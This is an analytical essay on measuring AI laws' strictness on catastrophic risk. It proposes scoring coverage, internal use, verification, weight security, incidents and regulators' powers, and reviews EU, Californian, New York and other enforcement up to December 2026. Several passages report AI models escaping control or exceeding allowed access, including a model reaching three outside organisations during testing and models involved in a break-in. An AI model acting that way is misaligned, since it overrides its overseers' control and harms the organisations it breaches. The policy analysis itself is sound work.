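| S | A binding law across sectors, binding duties for general-purpose or similar models, legal provisions on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles, and a penalty or other decision about a specific AI product |
| A | Any one of six kinds of legislation or rules, plus a decision or investigation concerning a specific AI product |
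| B | Any one of the six kinds of legislation or rules |
| C | A national strategy and ethical principles |
| D | Less than this |

A bill before the legislature satisfies one of the six legal conditions, and so does a law that promotes AI without imposing duties. A country with a binding AI law that includes duties for general-purpose models gets a B if its regulators haven't yet investigated any product. A country with only a bill gets an A if its privacy regulator has opened an investigation into a chatbot. This order is reasonable as a measure of whether regulators are active, but it is backwards as a comparison of how strict the laws are. The answers to the separate questions about binding duties would be much more useful for that comparison than the tier.

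A "no" in this study means that the researchers found no evidence in the listed sources, and the World Internet Conference cautions that an arrangement may still exist. The study could therefore overstate how prepared governments with good websites are relative to others. This may explain part of the large gap it found between high-income countries and the rest. The methods section describes researchers checking the evidence but gives no figure for how often they agreed.

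### Twenty-five criteria awaiting a full test

Prabhakar and colleagues designed their scheme for seven countries and the EU. It has 25 criteria in five categories: safety, whether institutions can carry out the policy, how much of AI development and use the policy covers, protection of individuals, and social and economic benefits. Coders divide each criterion into smaller items and score them from 1 to 5, where 5 means a fully specified provision. They must cite a legal or official text for every score.

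Current AI governance indices and mappings score a country's whole portfolio of official instruments rather than just its best-known law. The portfolio includes only instruments in force or adopted by a cutoff date. These two rules stop coders from picking the most flattering document or combining a repealed rule with its replacement.

The scheme's main advantage for measuring stringency is that it scores legal status separately. The EU and South Korean AI statutes each get a 5 on this item, and Singapore's model framework gets a 2 because companies may lawfully ignore it. Singapore's framework could still score higher than either statute on how clearly it describes a practice.

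These scores are only illustrative. The team has not yet applied the full scheme to any jurisdiction, so there is no evidence on whether independent coders would agree or whether high scores go with better enforcement.

A detailed law can also demand little. For example, a law could require developers to file a one-page safety summary and specify the recipient, the deadline, the fine and the date on which officials will review the rule. It would deserve a high mark for clarity, though developers would have to do very little to comply. The best criteria to borrow would be the safety criteria that cover more demanding features, such as whether outside testers are independent and whether a bad result must lead to a correction.

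The overall score is less suitable for comparing strictness because, under the default weights, safety makes up only a fifth of it. Social benefit and innovation make up another fifth, so a government could raise its total by funding start-ups. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to begin with the category results.

### Japan and Kenya on each measure

In the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, Japan and Kenya both have economy-wide provisions in all four areas but no binding law. Other measures treat the two countries quite differently.

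| Measure | Japan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Areas covered, in Schwab and colleagues | All four, with no binding law | All four, with no binding law |
| Rank by national weight, in the same paper | 3rd of 19 | 19th of 19 |
| Part of that ranking on democracy and AI governance, out of 10 | 8.33, the highest | 3.17, the lowest |
| Tier for laws and policies, applying the rules of the World Internet Conference | B or A | Outside the sample, but the same rules would give B or A |
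| What would count for Prabhakar and colleagues | The AI Promotion Act, adopted strategies and official guidance | Adopted strategies and official guidance, but not the pending bill |
| Stanford's count of laws | Included | Outside the G20, so not included |

Measures differ in how they treat Japan's AI Promotion Act, which has been fully in force since September 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that it authorises national planning and support for research. The government can also request information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but the Act has no fines or criminal penalties for companies. A count of statutes would include the Act, but Schwab and colleagues list no binding instrument for Japan, probably because they included only texts that define general-purpose AI or address its particular risks. Both results are correct under their own rules, but neither shows that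 Japan requires developers to do anything about catastrophic risk.

Kenya's result depends on whether a mapping counts drafts. Schwab and colleagues include bills and strategies, labeled by legal status, so Kenya covers all four areas in their mapping, even though its AI bill was still in committee when they finished coding and its only incident-reporting provision is a promise of a channel that doesn't exist yet. The rules of Prabhakar and colleagues would exclude the bill, which contains most of Kenya's strictest wording.

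The national ranking's part on democracy and AI governance averages up to seven inputs, two of which concern AI regulators and general AI legislation. The other five are published indices of topics such as corruption and readiness to use AI. Japan scores higher on this part than South Korea, although Korea has enacted binding duties for developers and Japan hasn't. Schwab and colleagues conclude that their ranking predicts very little about the rules a country makes.

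None of the scores measures how companies respond. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI uses check sheets to require testing before release and again after a major update. It applies only to suppliers who want to sell to the government, but they have a strong commercial reason to comply. Kenya's bill doesn't yet give anyone a comparable reason. Japan therefore probably puts more pressure on AI companies than Kenya. The evidence is thin, though, because the team interviewed experts on only three of its twenty jurisdictions.

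A dataset on catastrophic risk could record Kenya and Japan as having no binding duty to test frontier models. Separate columns could show Kenya's pending bill and Japan's purchasing rules, each with a date. If Kenya passed its bill, a researcher could change one entry without rescoring everything else.

### How the projects treat American state law

None of these three detailed projects scores California or New York separately, although California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are central to any comparison of frontier AI laws. Schwab and colleagues left out the United States. Prabhakar and colleagues exclude state law unless a study declares a different scope, so a US score under their default rules would omit both acts.

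The World Internet Conference allows researchers to count state rules towards a country's tiers, as long as they note where the rules apply. A duty found only in California could raise the tier for the whole United States, and a similar New York law might change nothing because the country had already met the condition. To find out whether New York is stricter than California, or whether either is stricter than the EU, a researcher would have to code each state separately.

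## Which features of an AI law matter for catastrophic risk?

Most features of an AI law have little to do with catastrophic risk, so a researcher has to choose which ones to score. One way is to work out how a catastrophe could happen, then look for points where a legal duty could prevent it.

### Three routes to a catastrophe

Suppose a developer releases a model that can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and a user gets past its safeguards and misuses it. Tests before release could have revealed this ability, and the developer could then have held the model back or made it safer. A law that only punishes the user applies only after the user has acted. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

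Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring that the developer applies to the public version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

**A developer loses control of a model before releasing it.** According to Apollo Research's report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies will use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that internal systems can be riskier than public ones because companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a system change code or start training runs. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was unreleased.

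A law can interrupt these routes at different points.

| Route | Before anything goes wrong | Once something has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a released model | Test for dangerous abilities and meet a safety standard before release | Report the incident; restrict or withdraw the model |
| Theft | Secure the weights from the start of training | Report the theft quickly; an order to withdraw the model won't recover the copies |
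| Loss of control before release | Assess the model before staff rely on it; let outsiders check | Report the event even if nobody is hurt; stop internal use; protect employees who raise the alarm |

### Eight dimensions, scored from 0 to 4

The scheme below has eight dimensions based on these points. A law gets the highest score whose conditions it fully meets, and a duty counts only if it covers at least one of the three routes. As in the scheme of Prabhakar and colleagues, a 0 means a confirmed absence, and coders mark unsettled items "not scorable". If lawyers disagree about what a law means, coders record both possible scores.

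The scores describe content only. Legal force has its own column, so a voluntary code can score 4 with the word "voluntary" beside it.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No duties for developers of general-purpose models | Duties exist, but no rule yet defines which models they cover | A fixed threshold, such as training compute | As 2, and an authority can add dangerous models below the threshold | As 3, and developers must tell the authority that they are covered |
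| Timing and internal use | No duties until harm occurs | Duties begin at release | Duties begin before release | Duties also cover internal use, but the rules don't define when they start | Developers must assess the model at a defined point before internal use |
| Safety standard | None | Developers must disclose safety information | Developers must follow a safety policy that they write themselves | Developers must meet an outside standard, but judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable | The rules or an authority set the limit on acceptable risk |
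| Independent verification | None | Developers must disclose whether outsiders checked the model | Outsiders must test models, with exceptions | Outsiders must test every covered model and see non-public information | As 3, and outsiders must also examine internal models, security and company decisions |
| Security of weights | None | Developers must disclose their security practices | Developers must follow their own security policy | Developers must meet a general standard, such as "adequate" protection | The rules name kinds of attackers that the security must withstand |
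| Incidents and near misses | No duty to report | Report serious harm, with no fixed deadline | Report serious harm by a fixed deadline | As 2, and report weight theft and escapes from control even if nobody is hurt | As 3, and report other near misses and groups of related small incidents |
| Authority to intervene | None | An authority can demand information or give advice | It can order a developer to reduce a risk | It can also restrict or withdraw a released model | It can also stop a release or internal use in advance |
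| Consequences | None of the four items listed below | One item | Two items | Three items | All four items |

The four items for consequences are a fine for breaking a safety duty, a maximum fine that rises with the company's size, legal protection for employees who report dangers, and a right for victims to sue under the law. Consequences is the only dimension that adds up separate features. Two laws can reach the same total with different features, so coders should publish all four answers.

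Each score needs evidence that another coder can check.

| Dimension | What the coder must cite |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Definitions of covered models and developers; the rule for changing them; a dated count of the developers they cover |
| Timing and internal use | The event that starts each duty; the definition of "deploy" or "place on the market"; research exemptions |
| Safety standard | The text of the duty, and who decides what is safe enough |
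| Independent verification | Who chooses the outsiders, what they can see, and any exceptions |
| Security of weights | The duty, when it starts and ends, and the strongest attacker it names |
| Incidents and near misses | The definition of an incident, the deadline, and what starts the clock |
| Authority to intervene | The power, its preconditions, and the penalty for refusing |
| Consequences | The penalty clause, the developers it covers, and any clauses on whistleblowers or private lawsuits |

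### What a compute threshold covers

Most frontier laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Lawmakers care about dangerous abilities, but developers can't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, whereas they can estimate how much compute they will use. Laws can also set a threshold for training cost. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, used $100 million.

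Compute thresholds can miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU threshold and a revoked US order count only training, not *inference*, the computation a model does when someone uses it. A model can make up for less training by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. In the paper's example, an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24, a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

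The same threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Most of those would be well behind the frontier, and checking them would take up a small regulator's time.

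Regulators also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical way to verify the figures or discover undisclosed training runs.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a different trigger in their own safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains. Capability is more closely related to catastrophic risk, but companies usually measure it themselves. A law therefore scores higher on the coverage scale if it combines a simple threshold with a power to add dangerous models below it.

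The EU scores 4 because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and providers must notify the Commission when their models cross it. California scores 2 because its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York also scores 2. It requires large developers to identify themselves, which is part of the condition for a 4, but nobody can designate a dangerous model that used less compute than the threshold.

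A lower compute threshold doesn't raise a law's score. A threshold of 10^23 operations would cover many harmless models, while one of 10^30 would probably cover none at present. Coders should record the threshold and how many developers it covers on a given date.

### Models that only the developer uses

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "an open question" whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's rules on general-purpose models mostly apply once a provider places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would still be covered, because one of the Act's recitals says a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that connects a model to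 its code and tools for its staff has arguably put a system into service.

A coder should therefore give the Act two scores for timing, 2 if it doesn't cover internal use and 3 if it does. The Code gets a 3. Signatories agree to evaluate models throughout development and to continue using them only if the risk is acceptable, but they choose when to run the evaluations. They have to send the AI Office a detailed report only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper explain that for a purely internal model, the Office mainly sees a general description of the company's procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

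California and New York also score 3. Both require large developers to explain how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. Companies also decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, even though no single change seemed important.

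The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill, shows why people coding laws for a comparison must check definitions. The bill would cover anyone who develops an advanced system for use in commerce, which seems to include internal systems. But its ban on deploying a system without complying applies only when the system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without breaking that ban.

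### Who decides what is safe, and who checks

On the safety standard, California scores 2 because companies must follow policies they write themselves. The EU Act scores 3 because its standard comes from outside the company. Signatories to the Code also promise not to proceed if a model's risks are unacceptable, but the Code still scores 3 because they define "acceptable" themselves. To score 4, a law would need something like a ban on companies releasing any model that a specified test shows can help with biological weapons.

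The verification scale draws on four levels of audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues. The lowest takes a few weeks and covers one system, using some non-public information. The next takes months and also covers the company's wider practices, using internal documents and staff interviews. At the third level, auditors would work with a company for years and could examine anything that concerned them. At the highest level, they would be able to detect deliberate deception.

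Brundage and colleagues don't think the two highest levels are feasible yet, so if a scale used all four, no law would score in the top two. On the scale used here, a 3 roughly corresponds to their lowest level and a 4 to their second lowest. A later edition could add a higher score if the researchers rescored every law.

To score 4, a law must require outsiders to look beyond the main product, because an accurate audit of that product alone can still mislead. Auditors might find that a company's public chatbot is well protected and never see an internal model with fewer safeguards and access to more tools. They might also approve a product that the company later connects to new software. California scores 1 because it only requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved. The Code scores 2 because it requires outside tests but allows exceptions.

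### After something goes wrong

On incident reporting, the EU Act without the Code scores 1 because it sets no fixed deadline. The Code scores 3 because it sets deadlines and covers theft of model weights by an outsider or by the model itself. It falls short of a 4 because a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report.

California and New York both score 2. Their clause on deception by models isn't enough for a 3, because theft and loss of control are reportable only after an injury or worse. Coders can record the two states' different deadlines as numbers, so the deadlines don't need to affect the score.

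The EU and California differ most in the power to intervene. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are enforceable because another article of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply, so a coder must cite both articles. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date these powers became usable. The EU scores 3, while California's SB 53 scores 0 because the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty but no official can order a change to a model.

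New York has a disclosure rule that resembles a licence, but it would be a serious error to score it as a power to stop dangerous models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the law doesn't let the regulator reject it because a model is dangerous. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for companies with revenue above $500 million.

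Almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied have the power to act on their findings. A body without that power would give its country a score of at most 1 on this dimension, however good its tests are.

New York scores 1 for consequences. Its law has fines but creates no right for private parties to sue, and Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in it comparable to California's. California scores 2 because it has both fines and whistleblower protection. The EU scores 3 if coders count its general whistleblower directive, though the Code's chairs wrote in 2025 that gaps in protection remained.

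Whistleblowers matter most on the third route, because customers and outside researchers can't see an internal model. California's new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed a model evading its controls would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

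### Scoring two security rules

Model weight security is a good test of the anchors because California and the EU each have a short rule on it.

SB 53, in the copy held by AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers. This requirement scores 2 rather than 1, the score for disclosure alone, because the developer must also comply with what it writes. It can't score 3 because the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company that promised only to encrypt the weights and limit access to them, and did so, would obey the law even if a competent criminal group could still steal the model.

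The coder should also note that "unreleased model weights" is ambiguous. It might mean the weights of a model that the company hasn't released, or any weights that the company hasn't published, including those of a chatbot that millions of people use. The score is the same on either reading, but the second covers far more of the models that a thief would want.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (text as published by the law firm activeMind.legal). This rule scores 3. "Adequate" is vague, but the company doesn't make the final decision about what it means, so the Commission could argue that encryption and access limits aren't enough. The rule doesn't score 4 because the article doesn't name any attackers.

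The Code requires signatories to protect their models against insiders and against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Because it names these attackers, it scores 4, marked as voluntary. A foreign intelligence service could spend much more. Under the Code, companies should also consider other attackers they expect, but it doesn't set a minimum for them. It also exempts any model less capable than one the public can already download, since stealing it would gain a thief little.

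The difference between scores of 2 and 3 reflects who sets the standard. It doesn't mean that the EU rule is 50% stricter or that European model weights are safer.

### Strict rules on other subjects

Many requirements in AI laws have little effect on any of the three routes. The EU Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties separately from the extra ones for models with systemic risk.

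An index that included copyright, privacy and labelling duties would measure the burden on companies better but protection against catastrophe worse. A developer could license every book it used, delete all personal data and label every image its model produced, which might cost more than its safety tests. The model could still help someone make a pathogen, and a thief could still copy it. China's pass mark for chatbot answers scores zero on the safety standard for the same reason.

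Some of these rules can also reduce catastrophic risk. A privacy law might make a company secure the servers that hold its users' data, and those servers might also hold its model weights. Coders should count such a rule only if its text covers model weights or the systems that store them. Otherwise a law's score would depend on where a company keeps its weights.

Breadth can also mislead. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison of the risks that different rules cover, the Code partly covers social harms such as addiction to chatbots, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't. This is a real difference between the laws, but it belongs in an index of consumer protection rather than one of catastrophic risk.

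### Objections to a catastrophe-focused measure

**This list of features depends on a judgment about which risks matter most.** Someone who finds loss of control far-fetched will see little reason to score how a law treats internal use, and someone who worries mainly about fraud or discrimination would choose different features. Experts disagree too. The World Internet Conference considers crime, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns now, and says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still poorly understood.

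Any list of features reflects a judgment about which routes to catastrophe matter. Researchers can name their index for what it measures and show how much the results depend on that judgment by recalculating the index without each route in turn. Without loss of control, for example, duties on internal models would matter less, but not zero, because thieves can steal a model before its release. If removing a route reversed the order of two laws, readers would know that the order depended on their view of that risk.

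**More intervention may not mean less harm.** A law can score 4 on authority for letting officials stop any model, even if they can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. They might block a model that would have helped companies repair their software before hackers attacked it. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". In banking, the early World Bank data showed no clear link between powerful supervisors and fewer crises. Schwab and colleagues also describe the writer Anton Leicht's view that countries without frontier developers can do little to constrain frontier development through their own laws. He thinks trying to do so is now counterproductive, and that these countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI.

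The scores measure how much a law requires at points where it could interrupt a catastrophe, so calling the total a "safety score" would claim too much. Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to prove that each measure prevents them, but researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether companies that must give outside testers access find more of their models' dangerous abilities before release.

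**The measure undervalues voluntary rules that companies follow.** According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks before any law required them. Voluntary texts can also influence companies more than statutes do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU's voluntary Code and only secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. Voluntary texts can be easier to update as well. The Code's chairs recommended revising it about every two years, while a legislature may take longer to amend a statute.

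Scoring content separately from legal force partly answers this objection because the Code scores higher than the Act on security and incident reporting. Legal force should still have its own column because a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which may be when the promise matters most. Another reason for a binding law, according to California's legislature, was that some developers weren't reporting enough, or consistently enough.

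A dataset should therefore also record which developers have accepted each voluntary code. The Code's security score of 4 better describes what a company does in Europe if it has signed the safety chapter and follows it, while the Act's score of 3 is the relevant one for a company that hasn't signed.

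## How can a measure tell whether a law is enforced?

The EU AI Act scores 3 for authority to intervene because the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. That power has been in the Act since 2024, but the Commission couldn't use it until 2 August 2026. A coder reading the Act would have given it the same score the day before that date and the day after.

A law's enforcement can differ from its text for other reasons. A regulator may have too few staff to use its powers, may prefer private warnings to fines, or may never hear about a violation. A company may argue that the law doesn't cover what it did.

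### What researchers can observe

| Indicator | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Powers in force | When the duty began, and when an authority could first enforce it | A single "in force" date hides any gap between the two |
| Who holds the powers | The body responsible for each duty | Several bodies may share a law, and some may not be operating yet |
| Staff and budget | People who work on the duty, and how many developers they oversee | Total staff includes people with other jobs |
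| Inspections and tests | How many, and how the regulator chose them | Inspecting only after complaints makes violations look more common |
| Information requests | Recipients, topic and date | A routine questionnaire and a response to an incident each count as one |
| Orders and penalties | The rule broken, the amount and any appeal | A low number can mean compliance or neglect |
| Compliance | The share of covered developers that do what the law requires, as checked by an outsider | Companies might have done the same without the law |

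Recording how the regulator learned of each problem also helps. After the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, a member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A regulator that learns only of problems companies choose to publish will record few violations.

Some existing comparisons include part of this information. A benchmark of 14 jurisdictions by the research firm Cullen International lists enforcement bodies, penalties and significant actions already taken, but only subscribers can see the details for each country.

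### Counting staff instead of powers

Stock market researchers have tested whether formal powers are a good measure of enforcement. In 2006, three of the economists behind the first shareholder index scored the powers of securities regulators, the agencies that police share trading. They found that these had little connection with the size of a country's stock market. The World Bank then advised that private monitoring and enforcement mattered more than public enforcement.

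Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, suspected the index was at fault because many regulators never use some of their powers. They therefore measured each regulator's staff per million inhabitants and its budget per billion dollars of GDP. Their main sample had staffing figures for 38 countries and budgets for 34. They repeated the tests on a smaller sample that relied on fewer estimates (30 and 26 countries) and a larger one that relied on more (53 and 46).

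Regulators' formal powers often didn't match their resources. France scored 0.77 on the index of formal powers, well above average, but its regulator's budget was $28,900 per billion dollars of GDP, about a third of the average. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources. Canada had nearly 39 staff per million people and Spain just over 8. Two indices of formal powers, both meant to measure public enforcement, had a correlation of −0.11.

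Jackson and Roe then reran the 2006 analysis on four outcomes: the total value of shares, trading volume, the number of listed companies and new share offerings. The resource measures had a statistically significant link with these outcomes in 14 of 16 tests, and the index of formal powers did in 3 of 12. In a later test with more controls, a budget increase of one standard deviation was associated with a near doubling of the size of the average country's stock market relative to its economy.

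The result is weaker than those figures suggest. A few unusual places strongly influenced it, such as Hong Kong, which has both a very large market and a very well-funded regulator. When Jackson and Roe limited the influence of unusual countries, the link stayed significant in 71 percent of tests with one method and 50 percent with another. The reported budget of Nigeria's regulator, relative to GDP, was four times that of the United States, which they thought might be due to a misplaced decimal point. Regulators' resources were also not closely linked to how efficient or stable markets were.

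The study also could not show whether good regulators or large markets came first. A good regulator may help a market grow, but a country with many shareholders also has more reason to pay for a good regulator. Jackson and Roe thought both were happening. *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), a summary by Jackson and Jeffery Zhang, reports that later research with better data has found that enforcement does affect markets.

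For AI, the comparison between the two kinds of measure is more useful than the size of the effect. There are too few frontier AI laws for a similar statistical test, but a researcher can still check whether a regulator with strong powers has staff to use them.

### Where enforcement stood in December 2026

| Rules | Duties apply from | Fines possible from | Known activity by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
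| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Information requests; two formal investigations reportedly in preparation |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products | The same dates | None possible yet |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2027 at the earliest | Grace period on fines |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | January 2026 | No penalty in news coverage |
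| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | None possible yet |
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | August 2023, under other laws | Lists of filed services; penalties announced by case or campaign |

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring software, in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). An index based on the Act's original text would count duties that companies don't yet have. The delay has little effect on a measure of catastrophic risk, because the dates for the duties on the most capable models did not change.

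South Korea's ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for fines, so a researcher who counted Korean fines in 2026 would find none and would learn nothing about whether developers had assessed their risks.

California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties since January 2026, so an empty enforcement record there is slightly more informative. But the Hugging Face break-in arguably fell outside SB 53's reporting duty, and the state's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

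New York's entry should be "not yet in force" rather than zero. In 2027, the measure should first record whether the new office has staff and how many developers have filed disclosure statements, because both should be visible long before any fine.

China has the longest enforcement record, and probably the hardest to interpret. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of generative AI services that have completed its filing process, and it counted 302 by the end of 2024. The lists show that companies use the process, but not how many applications officials rejected or what changes they asked for. In June 2025, the agency said that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots. No Western regulator has reported anything on that scale, but the campaign targeted things like face-swapping tools and false information,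 so it would be a mistake to count it as enforcement against catastrophic risk.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the powers that began in August: requesting information and documents, accessing models to evaluate them, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines.

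National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act. 高 reports that by March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance, which were due in August 2025. A single entry for "EU enforcement" would combine the AI Office, which is already sending requests, with national systems that barely exist in some countries.

Sources disagree even on how many people work at the AI Office. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's count of 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. It also quotes a policy researcher who says that only about 35 people work on enforcement. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) gives 71 for the two teams combined, and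 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of parliament before the powers took effect that the safety unit had more than 40 people.

These figures are mostly compatible, because they count different teams on different dates. But a researcher could report anything from 35 to 145 "enforcement staff" and cite a source for it. I would use the two teams' combined total of about 72 for all the rules on general-purpose models, and the safety team's 38 for systemic risk.

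Jackson and Roe divided staff by population, which makes little sense for AI because a regulator's workload depends on how many developers it oversees. If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk duties, as the EU Code's chairs expected, 38 people would be between 2.5 and 7.6 per provider. With 60 providers, there would be fewer than one per provider. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, and a dataset should leave them out until people fill them.

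### Information requests and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, says that more than thirty providers received requests but that the Commission hasn't published the full list. It says Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, so a coder using only that date would record them five days late.

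Two of the recipients now face closer attention: OpenAI, because of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic, because its model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The topics Virkkunen described include whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

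On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says they could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the correct entry is therefore "information requested", with a note about the press reports. Recording two investigations would mean relying on unnamed sources about a decision the Commission might still change.

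The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu points out that the definition of a provider, and the duties that follow from it, also depend on placing a model on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act.

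There are several replies to this defence. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. This is relevant to OpenAI, which reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The other model involved was already public, so the exemption gives OpenAI a weaker defence for that model. The exemption also doesn't cover real-world testing, which could count against both companies.

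I think the exemption is a serious argument when applied to the unreleased model, but a poor reason to assume that the whole case will fail. A dataset also needs to record both the date of the conduct and the date of any penalty. The companies disclosed both incidents in July, when their duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Without the date of the conduct, a fine in 2027 could look like a response to something that happened that year.

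A decision on the exemption could also change a text score. If a court ruled that the Act covers internal models, the Act's score for timing and internal use, which could now be 2 or 3, would be 3. A decision to investigate wouldn't change the score, since it would only show that the Commission thinks it has a case.

### What few penalties can mean

A country may have no penalties because its companies are careful or because its regulator is idle, and the number of penalties can't distinguish the two. A regulator might even be so well funded that nobody dares to break its rules. Jackson and Roe considered using fines and convictions as their measure but decided against it, partly for this reason.

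Enforcement and compliance can rise together. *Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) studied the US securities regulator from shortly after the Second World War to 2010, and found that when the regulator's resources grew, companies complied better and the regulator took more action. A large number of enforcement actions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies are widely breaking the law.

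A record of zero violations is informative only if the regulator inspects model releases, and it is more informative the more releases the regulator checks. If a regulator checks 40 randomly chosen releases and finds no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it checks five and finds none, the rate could be as high as 45 percent. Frontier developers release few models, so regulators will often have samples this small.

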